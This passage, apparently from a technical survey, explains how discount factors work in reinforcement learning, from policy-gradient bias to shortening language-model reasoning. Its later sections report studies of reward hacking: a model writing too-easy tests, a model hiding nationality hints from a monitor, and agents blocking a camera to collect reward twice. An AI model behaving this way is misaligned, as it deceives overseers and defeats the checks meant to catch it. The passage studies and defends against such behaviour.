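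The common update can disagree with the discounted goal even when mixing is fast. *Finite-Time Analysis of Importance-Corrected Momentum Actor-Critic over a Markovian Trajectory* (2026) gives an example that mixes fully in one step. The example is equivalent to a machine that costs 0.75 to run if it was idle the step before, and earns 0.25 if it was already running. The machine starts idle, γ is 0.5, and the program runs it with the same probability p at every step. At p = 0.5, the common update is exactly zero, so the program leaves p unchanged, although running the machine less would improve the discounted return.

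The formulas also show where the program ends up from other starting points:

| Direction that the program follows | Starting values of p that lead to always running the machine |
|---|---|
| Exact discounted gradient | Above 0.75 |
| Common update | Above 0.5 |
| Average-reward gradient | Above 0.375 |

The common update does not consistently maximize either discounted return or long-run average reward, because its result depends on the program's starting value. A program that starts at 0.6 learns to run the machine all the time. This earns 0.25 per step in the long run but has a discounted return of −0.5, when doing nothing would give 0. A program that starts at 0.4 learns never to run the machine and misses the long-run profit.

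### Whether the update is the gradient of anything

*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) shows that, in general, the common update is not the exact gradient of any objective. Its example has two decisions. The program first continues with probability p or stops. If it continues, it chooses a reward of 1 with probability q or no reward. The discounted return is γpq.

In the exact gradient, the terms for both decisions have a factor of γ, because the reward always comes one step after the start. The common update keeps that factor for the first decision, where it is inside Q, but drops it for the second. As a result, the update isn't the gradient of any function when γ is below 1. If it were, adding up the update along a route from p and q both close to 0 to both close to 1 would give the same total for every route. But the total is about 1 if we raise p first and then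 q, and about γ if we raise q first.

This does no harm in the example, since the common update raises both probabilities and ends at the best policy. A program can improve an objective without following its gradient. Nota and Thomas therefore give a second example, in which the program does as badly as possible. The program makes two decisions in a row and must use the same probabilities for both. Always choosing the first action gives rewards of 1, −2 and finally 100, while always choosing the second gives −1, 2 and finally −100.

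At γ = 0, the discounted goal depends only on the first reward, so the first action is best. It also gives the higher total reward, 99 instead of −99. But the common update uses only the immediate reward to evaluate each decision, and it weights both decisions equally. The first action's immediate reward is 2 higher at the first decision, but the second action's is 4 higher at the second. The program therefore learns to take the second action every time, which is the worst possible policy for both the discounted goal and the total reward.

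Nobody trains a program at γ = 0, but longer delays cause the same failure at γ = 0.99. For example, the second decision could come 500 steps after the first, and the final reward 1,000 steps after that. The discounted goal then gives the second decision a weight of less than 0.01, but the common update gives that decision full weight and gives the final reward almost none.

Nota and Thomas also reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library, including PPO. All eight omitted the γᵗ weight, and only one of the accompanying papers pointed this out. Two papers made false claims about the gradient. In a revised version from October 2026, Nota and Thomas stress that their theorem doesn't cover every feature of these programs, some of which reuse old data or add terms to the update.

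Kakade's abstract describes the biased gradient of average reward as the exact gradient of "a related discounted problem", which seems to contradict their result. Thomas's algebra suggests how both can be true. If we draw starting states in proportion to how often the current policy visits them, and hold those frequencies fixed, the common direction is the exact gradient of the discounted value. But when the policy changes, the frequencies change too, so the program is then working on a different problem.

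### An undiscounted goal with less noise

The common update can also be seen as complete. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) starts from an undiscounted objective, for which the weight on each decision should be 1. It then introduces γ into the advantage estimate to reduce variance, though this adds some bias.

The reduction can be large. If 1,000 future rewards vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, their plain sum has a standard deviation of about 32. Discounting with γ = 0.99 lowers this to about 7. The program can then more easily detect the effect of a single action, if that effect appears soon.

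*Generalized advantage estimation* combines the critic's prediction errors over several steps. Writing δₜ for the error at step t (the 1.8 in the earlier example), the estimated advantage is

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The second parameter, λ, lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the program relies on the critic after a single step, and at λ = 1 it uses all the later rewards it observed. Both γ and λ reduce the weight of later errors, but they bias the result differently. If the critic were perfect, the later errors would average zero and λ would cause no bias, but a γ below 1 would still underweight distant rewards. A designer with this undiscounted goal would therefore have no reason to set γ below 1 if the model were perfect and the data unlimited.

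*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) likewise treats the common update as a biased approximation to the undiscounted gradient. Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2021), in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors*, identify what the approximation leaves out. For episodes that end, they write the undiscounted value of the first state as

V₁(s₀) = V_γ(s₀) + (1−γ) E[V_γ(s₁) + V_γ(s₂) + …]

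where V_γ is the value discounted at γ. For example, at γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that follows the third state contributes 0.81 to the first term, and 0.09 and 0.10 through the values of the next two states. Together these make 1, as they should.

Changing the policy affects this total by changing both the discounted values and the states the program visits. The common update includes only the first effect, so Tang and colleagues call it a partial gradient of the undiscounted value. They argue that the second effect is harder to estimate because it requires values over the long horizon that programs use γ to avoid.

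They also derive a series of objectives that starts with the value at the lower of two discount factors. Each added term uses discounted values from later in the episode to move the objective closer to the value at the higher factor. This can take many terms. Between 0.99 and 0.999, each one reduces the bound on the remaining error by only 10%. Each term also adds noise when the program has to estimate it from data. In a small test with ten states, the error fell at first as they added terms, then rose slightly. Fewer terms worked better when the estimates were noisier.

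### Why the mismatch helps

In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022) tested why programs often do well with a discounted critic and an undiscounted actor. They used PPO on simulated robots, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps and 30 runs for each setting.

They first set undiscounted return as the goal and varied only the critic's discount factor, from 0.95 to 1. On all six robot tasks, the best factor was below 1, and a factor of 1 usually made the robots perform worse. An obvious explanation is that discounting reduces variance. To test this, they trained the critic on one step at a time instead of on the random total of all later rewards. The undiscounted critic then did better on four tasks, but factors below 1 were still preferable.

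Next, Zhang and colleagues gave this critic extra samples at each state, which should reduce the noise further. The extra samples generally did little harm with a discount factor of 0.99, but significantly reduced performance on four of the six tasks with a factor of 1. The researchers take this as a sign that the undiscounted critic made poor predictions for states on which it had not trained, so noise could not be the whole problem.

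They therefore removed the discount and had the critic predict the plain sum of a limited number of future rewards, with horizons of 16, 32 or up to 1,024 steps. An intermediate horizon usually worked best. But when they made the network learn all 1,024 horizons at once and used only one of them to train the actor, the longest horizon was almost always among the best. A short horizon seems to help because the network can specialize in features that predict the near future. Noise could still be part of the explanation, since the values for longer horizons may vary more from state to state.

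In a second set of experiments, the goal was the discounted return, whose exact gradient includes the weight γᵗ. Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary PPO, which omits this weight, with a version that includes it, on two robots at six discount factors each. Ordinary PPO did better in 8 of the 12 cases, even when they judged it by the discounted return.

They suspected that the late steps in an episode were useful for training, even though they hardly mattered to the goal. To check this, they built a program with two policies that shared most of one network. One policy controlled the robot and learned with the γᵗ weight. The other learned from the rest of each update, with weight 1−γᵗ, and affected the robot only through the shared part of the network. This program did better than the corrected PPO in all eight cases and roughly matched ordinary PPO in five.

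Finally, they reversed the sign of every reward once γᵗ fell below 0.05, which takes 299 steps at γ = 0.99. Training on the late steps now pushed the robot toward the opposite of what it needed to do early on, and ordinary PPO did much worse than both other programs in 10 of the 12 cases. Dropping the weight γᵗ therefore helps if late situations resemble early ones and call for similar actions. An Atari game whose later levels require different tactics may not meet this condition, but its score counts those levels in full anyway.

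### When the missing weight only changes the speed

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, prove that the common update still reaches the best discounted return if the policy is a table with separate entries for every state. They assume that the values are exact and that an episode can start in any state. Under these conditions, the program can correct the action in each state without affecting the others, so a wrong weight on a state changes only how fast the program learns there. In Thomas's example and the second example by Nota and Thomas, one parameter controls the action in several states, and the weights determine which state the parameter is set to suit.

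The common update can even be faster than the exact gradient. For a standard type of table with one best action per state, Wang and colleagues calculate how the remaining errors compare after long training. They divide each state's share of the total weight in the exact gradient by its share in the common update. The average of these ratios is the error under the common update relative to the error under the exact gradient. If two states have exact shares of 80% and 20% and common shares of 70% and 30%, the average ratio is 0.90, so the common update ends up with a 10% smaller error. If the exact shares are equal and the common shares are 30% and 70%, its error is 19% larger.

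There is no such guarantee for neural networks, but Wang and colleagues show that the difference between the two directions shrinks at least as fast as 1−γ. *Revisiting Estimation Bias in Policy Gradients for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that Adam, a widely used method for setting the size of each parameter's updates, also happens to reduce the effect of the bias.

### Raising γ towards 1

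Tang and colleagues report that raising the critic's discount factor to optimize the total score rarely works well in practice. They mention robot tasks with 1,000-step episodes, for which a factor of 0.999 would give a suitable horizon.

Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, bound how much total return a program can lose by training with a discount. The bound has three terms. Two vanish as the program's value estimates become accurate. The third is proportional to (1−γ) times the maximum episode length, so it remains even if the program solves the discounted problem perfectly. Raising γ reduces this term when episodes have a fixed limit. If the program can loop forever, the maximum length is infinite and the bound is uninformative at any γ below 1.

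Their example has two rooms and an exit. Moving from the first room to the second gives a reward of −1, and so does leaving from the second, for a total of −2. Returning to the first room instead gives a reward of γ. Each round trip therefore loses 1−γ without discounting, and a program that never leaves loses an unlimited amount. Yet its discounted return is −1, compared with −1−γ for leaving, so staying is better under the discounted goal at every γ.

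The example is less damaging than it seems, because the reward for going back changes with γ. If we fix that reward at 0.99, the example has a Blackwell threshold like any other finite problem, and leaving is the better choice for any discount factor above about 0.9967.

Yin and colleagues propose keeping a lower γ and changing the rewards. Their method sorts recorded episodes by total return and adjusts the rewards so that the discounted returns have the same order. In tests on four control tasks, with five runs per setting, this clearly improved programs trained at γ = 0.97. On walking tasks with up to 8,000 steps, programs trained this way at 0.99 also did better than programs trained on the unadjusted rewards at 0.999. At 0.999, discounted returns often exceeded 1,000, which Yin and colleagues think made them hard for the networks to learn. The method changes the size of the rewards and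 even the sign of some, but the programs trained with it collected more of the original reward.

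## Language-model training without discounting, and its return to shorten answers

Programs that train language models by reinforcement learning usually set γ to 1, which avoids the mismatch between a discounted critic and an undiscounted score. But the trained models often write longer answers than necessary, and some researchers have gone back to a γ below 1 to shorten them.

### One token per step

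A language model writes text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this fits the usual reinforcement learning framework. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. Adding a given token always produces the same new text, so all the randomness comes from the model's choices. An episode ends when the model writes an end token or reaches a maximum length.

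The model often gets just one reward, at the end of its answer. This may be a score from another model trained on human preferences, or the result of an automatic check, such as 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one.

With a single reward of at most 1, the return is finite without a discount. At γ = 1, the expected return is the probability of a correct answer, which is also the measure researchers use to score the finished model. Yang and colleagues call this setting standard and mathematically sound for answers of limited length.

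A lower γ would also reduce noise less here than it does for robots, because with only one reward, a discount shrinks the useful signal along with the noise. Many programs also no longer have a critic that might learn better over a short horizon. They use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question, then makes the tokens in answers that score above the group's average more likely and the tokens in the other answers less likely.

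Training with γ set to 1 can still favour shorter or longer answers. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies PPO with γ at 1 and λ at 0.95, a common combination. With λ below 1, the final reward mostly affects the last few dozen tokens. PPO then averages its loss over the whole answer, so the effect is weaker in longer answers. The paper shows that this favours shorter answers when the reward is positive and longer ones when it is negative. A model that keeps failing can therefore learn to write longer answers.

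### What each token costs

If γ is 0.9995, a correct answer is worth 0.61 after 1,000 tokens and 0.14 after 4,000. The longer answer would have to be about 4.5 times as likely to be correct to have the same expected value. The default of 0.99 from Atari games would be far too low, since it would make a correct answer worth only 0.00004 after 1,000 tokens.

The discount can be rewritten as a charge for each token. For a correct answer of K tokens,

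γᴷ = 1 − (1−γ)(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᴷ⁻¹)

At γ = 0.9995, the first token reduces the discounted value of a reward of 1 by 0.0005, the 1,000th by about 0.0003 and the 4,000th by about 0.00007. The reductions get smaller because each token removes the same percentage of the remaining value.

This penalty on length would remain if the correct answer were certain to arrive, and also if the program had a perfect model and unlimited data, because generating tokens would still take computing time. By the two tests, it is a preference, but not a pure time preference, since nobody thinks a correct answer matters less because 1,000 tokens came before it. If tokens were free and instant, the designer would have no reason to discount.

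Discounting can also make the model less accurate. Suppose a model can answer in 400 tokens and be right 91% of the time, or in 200 tokens and be right 90% of the time. At γ = 0.9995, the expected discounted reward is 0.745 for the longer answers and 0.814 for the shorter ones. The longer answers have the higher reward only if γ is above about 0.99994.

### Shorter answers at the same accuracy

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, use Blackwell's idea of a threshold to look for a discount that costs no accuracy. Write p for the probability that a policy answers correctly and L for the average length of its correct answers. When γ is close to 1, the discounted return is approximately

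p − (1−γ) p (L−1)

The first term is accuracy and the second is the charge for length. As γ approaches 1, the charge becomes too small to outweigh any fixed difference in accuracy. For γ close enough to 1, the best policy therefore has the highest accuracy available and, among policies that share it, the shortest correct answers. (The approximation's error is at most (1−γ)² times about half the square of the maximum length, so it is good only if 1−γ is small compared with one over that length.)

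Ayoub and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists if there are finitely many policies. The return of each policy is a polynomial in γ, and two different polynomials can cross only finitely often, so the ranking no longer changes above the last crossing. But a model in training has probabilities that can vary continuously, so the best setting may shift smoothly with γ without reaching a threshold, as with the manager whose mileage counter was broken. Ayoub and colleagues therefore apply the guarantee to the finished model when it always picks its most probable next token, because there are only finitely many such policies. However, training adjusts the version of the model that samples its tokens at random, and may not find the best policy of either kind.

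They also give a formula for how close to 1 the discount factor γ has to be. It depends on the number of possible texts, which is so large for any real model that the formula doesn't help in choosing γ. In practice, they first train the model without a discount, then search for the lowest γ that keeps the same training accuracy.

The discount applies only to the reasoning that comes before the final answer:

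reward = γᴷ × (reward for correctness) + (reward for formatting)

Here K counts only the reasoning tokens. Discounting the whole response lowered accuracy on one test by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, because the model sometimes left out required tags or dropped zeros from long numbers. The training also included a penalty for moving too far from a recent version of the model. Without this penalty, a model can learn to stop early before it has learned to reason briefly.

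Two smaller models trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and on the harder MATH dataset. Two larger models trained on another collection of maths problems and were tested on four other sets. All the training used GRPO.

| Model | Test | Accuracy without discount | Accuracy with discount | Tokens without | Tokens with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
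| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0% | 59.5% | 737 | 582 |
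| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0% | 10.7% | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.2% | 27.4% | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

Answers became 13% to 43% shorter, and accuracy mostly stayed within about a percentage point. The GSM8K and MATH figures average three training runs, so they are fairly reliable. The large gains on AMC and AIME are less reliable. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so Phi-4's gain there amounts to one or two more correct answers. The models trained with discounting could also sample more answers per question to make up for the shorter length, which may have helped them. Average answers stayed below 1,300 tokens even without a discount, so the savings may differ for models that reason at much greater length.

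### Why a tiny discount had an effect

In a separate experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, Ayoub and colleagues varied γ on GSM8K. Lower values reliably shortened answers but could reduce accuracy. They explain this as the trade-off their theory predicts when γ is too low. But the strongest discount they plot is 1−γ = 0.0000005, a thousandth of the discount at γ = 0.9995. At that setting, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens still receives 99.95% of the full reward.

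At that rate, 2,000 more tokens are worth writing to gain 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Answers in this experiment were limited to 1,536 tokens, so a policy that maximized the discounted return would lose less than 0.1 points. If accuracy falls by more than that, the cause is the training method, not the preference that γ represents.

GRPO itself is a likely cause. In its usual form, it subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all four answers in a group are correct, with lengths of 300, 400, 500 and 600 tokens. Their discounted rewards range only from 0.99985 down to 0.99970, but after normalization the shortest answer scores about +1.3 and the longest about −1.3. In a group with two correct and two wrong answers, the scores are about +1 and −1. A difference in length that barely changes the stated objective can therefore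 affect training as strongly as the difference between right and wrong. All-correct groups are common when a model already solves most of the problems, as these models do on GSM8K.

Programs usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. If the constant is 0.0001, the scores of ±1.3 shrink to about ±0.5, and a stronger discount makes them larger again. This would explain why such tiny changes in γ still matter. It also means nobody can read the designer's penalty per token directly from γ.

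Ayoub and colleagues put accuracy first and use γ to choose among equally accurate policies, so in theory any value above the threshold would do. They do prefer short answers, but the exact value of γ is a program setting and isn't based on a price per token either. A designer who knew that price would accept some loss of accuracy for a large enough saving.

### Charging for tokens openly

A designer can instead leave γ at 1 and subtract a fixed amount per token. Ayoub and colleagues describe a small penalty of this kind as equivalent to discounting. For correct answers, both do favour the shorter one, but they treat wrong answers differently:

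| Answer | Value at γ = 0.9995 | Value with a penalty of 0.0001 per token |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Correct, 4,000 tokens | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0 | −0.10 |
| Wrong, 4,000 tokens | 0 | −0.40 |

Under the discount, the length of a wrong answer does not affect the reward. Suppose two policies are both right 80% of the time. The first uses 500 tokens when it is right and 3,000 when it is wrong, an average of 1,000, while the second always uses 600. The first policy scores higher than the second under the discount but lower under the length penalty.

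The difference also affects hard problems. If 4,000 tokens of reasoning give a 20% chance of success, the discounted value is 0.03, so trying is better than giving up. With the penalty, the value is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, so stopping at once is better. The right choice between the two methods depends on why the designer wants shorter answers. Someone paying for computing time pays for wrong answers too, and should probably prefer the penalty. The discount also subtracts less for each further token, whereas ordinary language models need more computation per token as the text grows.

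A discount works even worse if wrong answers earn −1 instead of 0. At γ = 0.9995, a wrong answer then scores −0.61 after 1,000 tokens and −0.14 after 4,000, so the model gains by delaying a wrong answer. An explicit length penalty avoids this, and anyone who reads the reward function can see how much reward the designer would give up to save a token.

The right discount factor may also vary from one request to the next. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) notes that the standard methods for training on human feedback have not used discounting, but suggests that reasoning models may need it. More reasoning tends to improve accuracy, so without a penalty, training can keep lengthening the answers, and some advanced models write a lot even when asked for 2 + 3. The paper proposes training one model with several discount factors, each paired with an instruction, such as "Work as quickly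 as possible" for a low factor and "Take as much time as needed" for a high one. The discount would then express a preference that the user had stated in words.

### Discounting each token separately

Yang and colleagues note that setting γ below 1 to limit answer length remains largely unexplored. In the usual form they describe, each token's return depends on how many tokens follow it. In a correct 1,000-token answer at γ = 0.9995, the first token has a return of 0.61 and the last a return of about 1. Ayoub and colleagues instead give every token of the answer the same discounted reward.

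The common update discounts token by token but leaves out the γᵗ weight in the exact policy gradient. With that weight restored, the factors for the tokens before and after token t multiply to γᴷ for every token, so giving every token the same discounted reward follows the exact gradient of the discounted goal.

*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) uses token-by-token discounting in PPO, with a separate discount factor for each kind of reward. The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already learned to write long chains of reasoning. A low factor worked best for a penalty on repetition, because it concentrated the penalty on the tokens that caused the repetition. Higher factors worked better for correctness and for a penalty on exceeding the length limit. When the factor for correctness was too low, performance fell and the model switched approaches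 more often, quickly abandoning those that did not seem to lead to a correct answer right away.

The low discount factor for repetition is a training device. The designer dislikes repetition equally wherever it occurs, and the discount would be unnecessary if training could identify exactly which tokens caused it. A low discount factor for correctness would also save tokens, but this experiment suggests it may do so by cutting off reasoning that needed more time.

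### Discounting after uncertain tokens

Chawla, Salvi and Baidya (2026), in *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO*, tie the discount to the model's own uncertainty. They measure this by *entropy*, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it strongly favours one. They scale entropy to lie between 0 and 1, and multiply the update for token t by

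wₜ = e^(−α(H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₜ))

where H is the entropy at each token and α sets the strength. The reward for the answer stays the same. Most actor-critic programs discount the rewards but not the updates, and this method does the reverse. One version applies the weights to every answer, and another only to answers that score below the group's average, so that the model still learns fully from its successes.

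With α at 0.5, the discount weakened during training. For the larger of the two models, average entropy fell from 0.029 early in training to 0.009 by the end. This corresponds to a rise in the per-token discount factor from about 0.986 to 0.995, and in the effective horizon from 69 tokens to about 217.

The method exists because a single sampled token gives a noisy learning signal when the model was unsure what to write. But the weights accumulate, so an uncertain token near the beginning keeps almost its full weight, while uncertain tokens reduce the weight of a confident calculation later in the answer.

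The evidence for a benefit is thin. Chawla and colleagues tested the models on 500 GSM8K problems, with one training run per setting. The 3-billion-parameter model finished with an accuracy of 84.6% under ordinary GRPO, 84.8% under the first version and 84.6% under the selective version. It had also scored 84.6% before training, though Chawla and colleagues then lowered this baseline to allow for differences in the prompt. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 68.6% under the selective version and 66.0% under GRPO, but the margin of error was about four points and the selective version trained for 20% longer. After the same amount of training as GRPO, the selective version scored 67.0%.

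They also report that the selective version made rewards during training 3.6 times less variable on the larger model but more variable on the smaller one. These comparisons are unreliable because the figures for ordinary GRPO are identical to the last digit for both models, which suggests a copying error.

This discount is meant as a training device, since unlimited data would average out the noise it is supposed to reduce. However, the discount would not necessarily disappear on its own. Entropy measures how widely the model's probability is spread over possible continuations, so it may stay high in a fully trained model where two phrasings are equally good. The formula would then keep discounting everything after that point.

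### Raising γ during training

Some programs for games start with a low γ and raise it as they learn. Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026), in *Fibration Policy Optimization*, consider this for language models because of a problem with an older method, *trust region policy optimization* (TRPO). TRPO guarantees that each update improves the policy, provided that the new probabilities stay within a certain distance of the old ones. The permitted distance is

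(1−γ)/(8γ)

which is about 0.0013 at γ = 0.99, 0.00006 at 0.9995 and zero at 1. At γ = 1, the only update with a guarantee is to change nothing.

Starting the discount factor γ below 1 would allow larger steps at first. Li and colleagues call this impractical for language models because the reward usually comes only at the end and is all or nothing, which makes estimates of the discounted reward unstable. A calculation supports their view if training starts with a low factor. At γ = 0.99, the expected discounted reward is 0.06 for a 50-token guess that is right 10% of the time, but 0.00004 for 1,000 tokens of reasoning that is right 90% of the time. The model would first learn to guess, and would have to learn to reason again as γ rose.

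Starting γ at 0.9999 would do much less damage, since the guess would be worth 0.10 and the reasoning 0.81. But the permitted distance for each update would then be only about 0.00001, so there would be little to gain. Li and colleagues instead keep γ at 1, give up TRPO's exact limit and let the designer choose how far each update may go.

They also claim that training language models effectively requires γ = 1, because later tokens must not count for less. This is too strong for a designer who wants short answers, as Ayoub and colleagues do, but it holds for one who cares only about correctness. For the second designer, a lower γ early in training could only be a training device, and a program with a perfect model would start with γ = 1.

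## Whether a training discount becomes the system's own time preference

Researchers trained Atari programs with γ = 0.99 but ranked them by final score, so their training objective differed from what they wanted. The trained program also makes trade-offs over time whenever it acts, and these may match neither the γ in the code nor the designer's wishes.

Training uses γ only to decide how to adjust the policy, so the trained policy doesn't contain γ. At γ = 0, the agent at the fork goes left for an immediate reward of 1 instead of right for a later reward of 2. But if the designer adds a bonus of 3 for turning right, the agent turns right even at γ = 0, as a patient agent would. As Pitis's proof implies, someone who sees only the policy can't work out which γ produced it.

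### Agents that cooperate with their future selves

The rest of the training process can also undo the effect of a low γ. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
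|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 but lowers the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Cooperating gives a higher discounted return whenever γ is above 0.5, so an agent trained at γ = 0 should defect.

Krueger and colleagues wanted the program to defect, because they were looking for ways to stop programs from changing their own future circumstances. For example, a news recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks could improve its score by making its users more predictable.

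Each agent had one adjustable number that set its probability of defecting. When a standard policy-gradient method adjusted this number at γ = 0, the agents almost never learned to cooperate. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop of *population-based training*, which trains many agents in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals between replacements, the agents often learned to cooperate, although γ was still 0 in the inner loop.

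Cooperation appeared even when the outer loop selected agents after a single step, so it doesn't depend on a longer interval in which earlier cooperation can raise later rewards. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it is probably getting 0, while a habitual defector gets −0.5. A defector gets more than a steady cooperator only just after it switches from cooperating.

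Krueger and colleagues tested the two explanations separately. They first used an outer loop that maximized the total reward over each interval, and cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step. They then tried Q-learning at γ = 0 with no outer loop, so that only the correlation between successive moves could mislead the agent. The agent mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. This result is fragile, because the agent always learned to defect unless they started it as if it had just cooperated and gave it an invented memory of a bad reward for defecting.

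The agents in the policy-gradient tests observed nothing and had only one number to adjust, so they couldn't have been planning. Their behavior served later rewards because the outer loop had selected for it.

Moving the agents between copies of the environment, so that each agent's cooperation benefited another, returned cooperation almost to its original level. With ten agents and one-step intervals, however, it still occurred up to 20% of the time. The same remedy failed in a simulated news service, where population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner but also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. These effects of recommendations were built into the simulation, so it provides no estimate of their size in real services.

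### Short horizons as a safety measure

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want. In some hacks, an early action that looks harmless sets up a later payoff. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to prevent these by training each action only on its immediate reward, which they note is equivalent to γ = 0. That reward includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The program can still learn long plans if each step looks useful to the overseer.

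In the first environment used to test MONA, a language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code, which is scored on those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were correct but too simple. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, more thorough tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code was better. Both methods used the same rewards at each step and differed only in whether the reward for the code also influenced how the model learned to write tests.

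In the second environment, the model must rewrite a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicts the correct decision, and cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to hint at it, for example by describing the same finances in a more negative tone. It scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality, and did much worse when the researchers changed only the nationality. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing it made no difference.

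The third is a small grid where a program should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so a program that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. Programs with long horizons learned to block the camera, and those with a one-step horizon didn't. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the overseer's estimates, the program needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise some horizons gave good results without hacking.

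In the code for this grid, γ alone may reveal little about the training horizon. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) keeps the published setting of γ = 1 and shortens the horizon by cutting the program's experience into episodes of one or a few steps. Rewards after the cut don't count at all. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an ordinary discount, unlike a cutoff, doesn't guarantee that later rewards will have no influence. At γ = 0.9, a hack that earns a reward of 10 after 20 steps is still worth about 1.2, more than an immediate reward of 1.

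The overseer must also judge actions by their predicted results, not their actual ones. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a frozen model, the hidden hints came back. In the extreme case, if an overseer waited until the end of the episode and reported the total reward as approval, training at γ = 0 would be the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

### What the short horizon costs

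MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Rejecting such moves would only make the system worse at Go, where the reward for winning is exactly what the designer wants. When the reward is imperfect, MONA can produce results closer to what the designer wants than ordinary training does, as it did in the programming task.

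They didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because people could probably still detect and correct those systems' hacks. The method can't stop a hack that takes a single step, such as code that recognizes the test cases and returns stored answers. A model trained this way could also still have long-term aims it acquired elsewhere, just as a model trained to predict one token at a time can still write a coherent paragraph.

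The quality of the overseer may be the harder problem. In data released with the original work, a neural network trained in the ordinary way on the camera grid hacked 91.5% of the time. With MONA and exact approval, it hacked 0.0% of the time and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the exact approval with predictions from a trained classifier. The best version never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training, which is plausible, since that run had 1,536 steps and the original experiments had about a million. But a program that usually fails at the task may also be too weak to find the hack, so we can't conclude much yet from the absence of hacking.

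### A safeguard against a wrong reward

MONA's short horizon looks like a pure time preference under both tests. The designers would keep it even if the later reward were certain to arrive, because they fear hacks that reliably pay off. They would also keep it if the program had a perfect model and unlimited data, because these would make hacks easier to find. But the designers do care about later results, and use an overseer to take them into account.

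The two tests concern the world and the learner's knowledge, but here the reward itself is in doubt. Jiang and colleagues shortened the planning horizon because a program with little data can overfit. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish overfitting from reward hacking, which can happen even when a program generalizes perfectly. Their short horizon is best described as a safeguard that would become unnecessary if the reward captured everything the designers wanted.

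A low γ may have been an unplanned safeguard in *What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography* (Théberge, Descoteaux and colleagues, 2023). The programs in that study trace nerve fibres through brain scans in short steps, and earn a reward at each step for following the local direction of the fibres. A program can earn more by turning round and looping through the brain's white matter than by finishing the path. It loses some reward when it first turns, because the path no longer follows the fibres, and a low γ gives less weight to the reward it would earn later by looping.

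A search over settings selected a γ between 0.5 and 0.85 for most of the programs. Earlier work had suggested that higher values gave better results, but it included no tests below 0.85. Théberge and colleagues hypothesize that a low γ may discourage looping because the later rewards no longer make up for the penalty for turning. If turning incurs a penalty of 2 and looping then earns 1 per step for 20 steps, those later rewards are worth a total of about 1 at γ = 0.5 and 18 at γ = 0.99. They would prefer to fix the reward itself, by rewarding programs for connecting two regions that are plausibly linked.

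### Asking language models to choose

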